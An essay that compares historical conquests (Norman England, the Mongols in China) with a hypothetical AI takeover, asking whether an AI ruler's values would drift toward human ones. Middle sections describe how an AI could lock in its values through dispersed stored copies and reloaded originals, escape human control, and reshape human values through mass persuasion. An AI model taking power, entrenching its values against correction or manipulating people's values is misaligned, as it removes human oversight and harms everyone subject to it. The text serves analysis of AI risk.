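In the winter of 1069–70 William I led an army into northern England against local rebels and a Danish invasion force, in a campaign historians call the Harrying of the North. The chronicler Orderic Vitalis wrote that 100,000 people died in the famine that followed. History Today's *The Harrying of the North* doubts this round number but finds tens of thousands believable. England then had little more than two million people. Another chronicler, Symeon of Durham, wrote that no village between York and Durham was still inhabited and that the land lay uncultivated for nine years. In 1086 Domesday Book still listed a third of the available land in Yorkshire as "waste".

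*William the Conqueror's Harrying of the North, 1069–1070* (2023) disputes much of this picture. Orderic and Symeon wrote two generations after the campaign, and each had his own agenda in describing William's cruelty. The paper argues that the Harrying was a routine military operation that did unusual damage because it took place in midwinter. Writers at Evesham and Beverley, closer to the events, described a refugee crisis and a famine that was probably local. "Waste" in Domesday Book meant land that gave its lord no surplus, and the Harrying was only one cause of it.

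That is a good reason not to estimate the dead from Domesday Book, but a weaker reason to think that few people died. Northern refugees must have been desperate if they got as far as Evesham, which is more than a hundred miles south of York. The 2023 study denies that the Harrying was genocide, a question that depends heavily on William's intentions. His intentions matter less here, because a family that lost its grain to his soldiers could starve whatever he meant to do.

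The merger FitzNigel described came more than a century after that winter and excluded the villeins, so many of the survivors' great-grandchildren were probably still not part of it.

### The population of China

Estimates of the losses in China are far larger and even less certain. *Fact or Fiction?* (Deng 2003) uses official counts of households, because the Song and the Jurchen taxed individuals under different rules and households were the only unit that both registered. The two states together had 19.5 million households in 1195, and the Yuan had 13.4 million in 1330. Deng multiplied both numbers by 5.77, the average household size in 47 censuses from other periods. By this estimate, the population fell 31 per cent, from 112.7 million to 77.3 million.

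But a person missing from a census may not have died. *China under Mongol Rule*, an outline for a university lecture, gives both the traditional explanation of war, murder and plunder and the historian Timothy Brook's explanation that the census undercounted people. Deng generally defends Chinese censuses, partly because officials were good at arithmetic. He makes an exception for the Yuan, which appointed illiterate men to office, so he has less reason to trust his figure for 1330 than the one for 1195.

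Disease may account for some of the deaths. The China Project's *A Mongol siege, the Black Death, and the end of two dynasties* describes the historian Robert Hymes's hypothesis that Mongol armies unwittingly carried plague-infected rodents into China with their food stores. Disease broke out in a series of besieged cities, nearly always after the siege had ended and the soldiers had mixed with the inhabitants. The hypothesis depends on plague already being native to Gansu, in north-west China, in the thirteenth century, which nobody has yet established. If Hymes is right, the conquest killed many people the Mongols did not want to kill.

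The losses also varied by region. Northern China lost more than a third of its population between 1211 and 1234, according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's summary of Jinping Wang's book *In the Wake of the Mongols* (2018). In the south, the population of former Song territory had fallen by about half by 1291, according to the historian Wu Songdi, whom Deng cites in *Main Socio-economic Trends in Ming Qing China* (2023). Deng's account of the Mongols is harsh throughout and sometimes overstated. For example, he writes that they abandoned the civil service examinations but doesn't mention that the court restored them in 1313.

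By contrast, the economic historian Li Bozhong argues in *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?* that the Mongols had largely given up massacres by the time they reached Jiangnan, the rich region around the lower Yangzi, and that its population grew under their rule. His estimate of the whole region's population before the conquest is based on figures from only three prefectures. Both he and Wu could be right if other parts of the south suffered much more than Jiangnan.

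| Area | Earlier population | Later population | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All China | 120 million, about 1200 | 70 million, 1290 | −42 per cent | *China under Mongol Rule* |
| All China | 112.7 million, 1195 | 77.3 million, 1330 | −31 per cent | Deng, from household counts |
| Northern China | – | – | More than a third lost, 1211–1234 | Harvard-Yenching Institute |
| Former Song territory | – | – | About half lost by 1291 | Wu, cited by Deng |
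| Jiangnan | About 8 million, late Song | About 10 million, early Yuan | +25 per cent | Li Bozhong |

Even if nine-tenths of the fall in Deng's figures came from bad records, disease and lower birth rates, the remaining tenth would be 3.5 million people. The Mongols finished conquering the north in 1234, about 26 years before Kublai took the throne and began issuing edicts about a ruler's duties to his people.

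Nothing a conqueror's descendants come to believe can repair such losses. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might reply that later generations will greatly outnumber the dead, and that a change in their rulers would matter enormously to them. That is a fair reason to care about absorption after a takeover, but it assumes enough people survive to have descendants.

### Who still has influence afterwards

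People can survive a conquest and still lose their influence over their rulers. Before the Mongols came, Confucian scholars were the leading group in northern Chinese society and could enter government through the examinations. According to May's (2018) review of Wang's *In the Wake of the Mongols*, when the Jurchen state collapsed, Daoist and Buddhist clergy took over the management of local resources, down to the village level, and became the new elite in many places. Some scholars became soldiers or farmers, while others made a living copying texts and writing sermons for the clergy. The Ming later tried to reduce the power of the religious orders, but for a long time they failed.

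Mongols who wanted local partners in the north would therefore often have dealt with clergy, which may be another reason Confucian ideas had so little effect on them. After an AI takeover, the people with the most influence might likewise be those the AI found useful or easy to deal with, and their values could be unlike most other people's. Total human influence would probably fall too. In the earlier model of an AI thinking at human speed, if human influence is halved, the AI's values settle only a third of the way towards human values instead of halfway.

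### Why AI might leave no interval

An AI that did not need people's work would lack the conquerors' main reason for keeping their subjects alive. People's survival would then depend on whether it cared about them or at least saw no reason to kill them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. That civilisation might later take an interest in human values, but if everyone had died, it could learn about them only from what people had left behind.

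Lock-in could end the interval even if people survived. MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in from a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Values become locked in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible, and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that range.

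This definition of lock-in covers more than cases where outsiders can no longer change the ruling values. It includes rulers who could change their minds but won't. It could even include an AI that was certain to adopt human values, since the outcome would be settled while its values were still changing. Lock-in therefore prevents absorption only if it roughly preserves the values the AI has when it takes power.

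Finnveden and his co-authors describe how a dominant power could preserve its values. It would write them into a constitution and train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in command of the government, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and their weights changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

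An AI that had taken power for itself could protect its own values in the same way. The Normans who became English were mostly descendants of the men who had fought at Hastings, and a stored original would block this kind of change across generations. By Henry II's reign, his treasurer could not tell a Norman from an Englishman. Had the Normans had a stored original, William I as he was in 1066 could have examined the treasurer and dismissed him for this.

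The method only works if its user can give an AI a chosen goal and check that the AI still has it. People can't yet do this reliably, and an AI that escaped their control would be evidence that they can't. The AI might have the same difficulty with successors more capable than itself. It could keep exact copies of itself instead, but they would cope badly with a changing world unless they learned, and learning might change their values. The AI's values could therefore still change for a while after a takeover, though nobody knows for how long.

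A short period of secure power might be enough to close them. MacAskill imagines rulers who can expect to stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to fix values permanently.

Absorption after a takeover could bring an AI's values much closer to human values, but only if the AI's openness to influence declined slowly. Suppose the difference in values would halve every h years if the AI stayed as open as it was at the start, but its openness halves every T years. The share of the difference that never disappears is then e^(−T/h). If h is 15, 94 per cent of the difference is permanent when openness halves every year, 51 per cent when it halves every ten years, and 4 per cent when it halves every fifty. If h is 50,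 the figures are 98, 82 and 37 per cent.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He calls his own main account of lock-in hand-wavy, and he had no detailed technical report to rely on, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is still about technology that nobody has built.

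In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson doubts that one AI would suddenly outgrow all others. He also objects that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values could not last forever. The first objection matters more here. METR's later measurements make a fast takeoff somewhat more plausible, but they don't show that a single system would outgrow the rest. The second matters less because values locked in for only a thousand years would be enough to defeat a hope based on the Norman timetable.

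### Slow transfers and rival powers

If power passed to AI in small steps, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people might keep some influence for decades, so T in the formula would be long. But h would probably lengthen too, because each job or public office people gave up would leave them with less influence.

Several AI systems might also compete for power without any winning outright. MacAskill regards competition as one of the main reasons societies change, and a ruler with no rivals would not face that pressure. Competition can also give subjects some leverage, as it did for Ghazan's Muslim allies during the fight for the Persian throne. People might have similar leverage over competing AI systems if they still controlled something useful to those systems, such as data centres, land or an army. If people controlled nothing useful, the systems would have more reason to make deals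 with one another.

A balance of power could also preserve values indefinitely. If defence became much easier than attack, each power could hold its territory and fix its own values there. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, where whoever arrived first might never be forced out. Rival powers could also sign treaties and build robot armies that would not break them. These arrangements would protect people who already held a secure share of power, or whose interests one of the AI systems already cared about, but would do little for anyone still waiting for the AI to change.

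### Learning the culture before taking power

An AI that had already learned human culture would need much less absorption after a takeover. Similarly, the Jurchen founder Aguda held a post in the Chinese order before he took power, unlike Genghis Khan. Franke describes Aguda as starting from the middle of the ladder. He adds that most founders of native Chinese dynasties came from the ruling minority, and that the exceptions, the founders of the Han and the Ming, rose through many intermediate ranks.

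Today's AI systems are more like Aguda than Genghis in this respect. They know the languages and laws of the people around them, and people give them jobs with limited authority. Aguda's position also seems to have shaped what he wanted. When he asked the Liao emperor for recognition, he wanted the two rulers to treat each other as elder and younger brothers and to send envoys for each other's birthdays, which Franke sees as a request for equal status and coexistence. An AI that valued people's recognition in this way would have a reason to keep them alive and listen to them even after it stopped needing their work.

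But the Jurchen were familiar with Chinese ways and still went on to conquer, and having a place in the hierarchy doesn't always make people value that place. According to one chronicle, the Jurchen recognised a Mongol chief as a subordinate ruler in 1147 and sent him generous presents every year, after which he called himself an emperor. If the story is true, the Mongols once had a place in the Chinese order too, yet Genghis and his advisers never used it to justify his rule. Likewise, an AI trained and employed as an assistant may not care about being one.

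The idea of a takeover by an AI that shares human values also has a problem. A takeover is by definition against human wishes, so an AI that carried one out would already have rejected people's wish to govern themselves. But conquest is as human as self-government, and human writing is full of admiration for conquerors, so an AI could have thoroughly human values and still treat people as Cortés treated the Aztecs.

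If early learning nevertheless makes the difference, the decisive period is before the takeover, while developers can still choose the training data and correct the results. That brings the argument back to its stricter reading, and how long the Normans took to be absorbed has little bearing on it. Tice and colleagues' results with extra training text are encouraging, but they concern only the values a model displays.

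Lock-in would make mistakes in that period very harmful. Suppose training removed nine-tenths of the difference between an AI's values and human ones, and the AI then took power and quickly locked in its values. Nearly all of the remaining tenth would be permanent. Whether that would be a disaster would depend on which differences remained. MacAskill thinks even futures controlled by different groups of humans would probably vary dramatically in value, which suggests that a small difference could matter a great deal.

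Preserving human values perfectly could be harmful too. An AI that had absorbed and fixed the English values of 1066 would have kept slavery legal. MacAskill has a related worry that moral progress may end if a society designs its successors and chooses the values of every new mind. Moral progress may depend on new generations replacing old ones, just as the physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them.

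### When people change instead

People and AI could also come to agree because people changed. Katja Grace, in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, imagines an AI that is too weak to take over the world but has an unusual value, such as a liking for red vertical stripes near the letter X. She thinks it would usually do better to promote this value openly than to hide it and wait for a chance to seize power. It could write about the stripes, design a logo that people would copy, or, if it talked to billions of people every day, speak as though everyone already liked the stripes. Influence over one per cent of the world might be worth about one per cent of the future on average, and a weak AI would be far more likely to get that than to get everything.

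An AI that argues for its values in public would at least be easier to notice than one that hides them. But powerful attempts to change human values could begin well before any AI was able to take over. Grace thinks that, at worst, such attempts could cause people to lose everything they care about. She is not sure the change would be bad, though. If people enjoy talking to each other, and AI gradually alters their words and symbols to suit some obscure taste of its own, both the people and the AI may be better off. One reader replied that it depends on how much the AI wants. People could easily live with an AI that wanted a few stripes, but not with one that wanted them to spend all their time making stripes.

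Conquered people sometimes change for the better. The English gave up the slave trade under a foreign king, if William of Malmesbury was right. But the original hope was that an AI in power would come to care about what people care about, and even a good change in people would not fulfil that hope.

Suppose people's values start at 1 on a scale and the AI's start at 0. If the AI's values move to 1, people get a ruler that wants what they wanted. If people's values move to 0 instead, the difference also disappears, perhaps with the same half-life, but what they used to care about has no more influence than before. A researcher who measured only the difference could not tell these outcomes apart.

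Asking people afterwards whether they were content would not settle the question either. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because their rulers would have designed them to. Persuasion gives much less control over people's beliefs than design does, and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. It would be fairer to ask whether people would have accepted the change beforehand if they had known how it would come about. An AI could ask a stored copy of its earlier self, but the people who held the old human values would eventually be dead.
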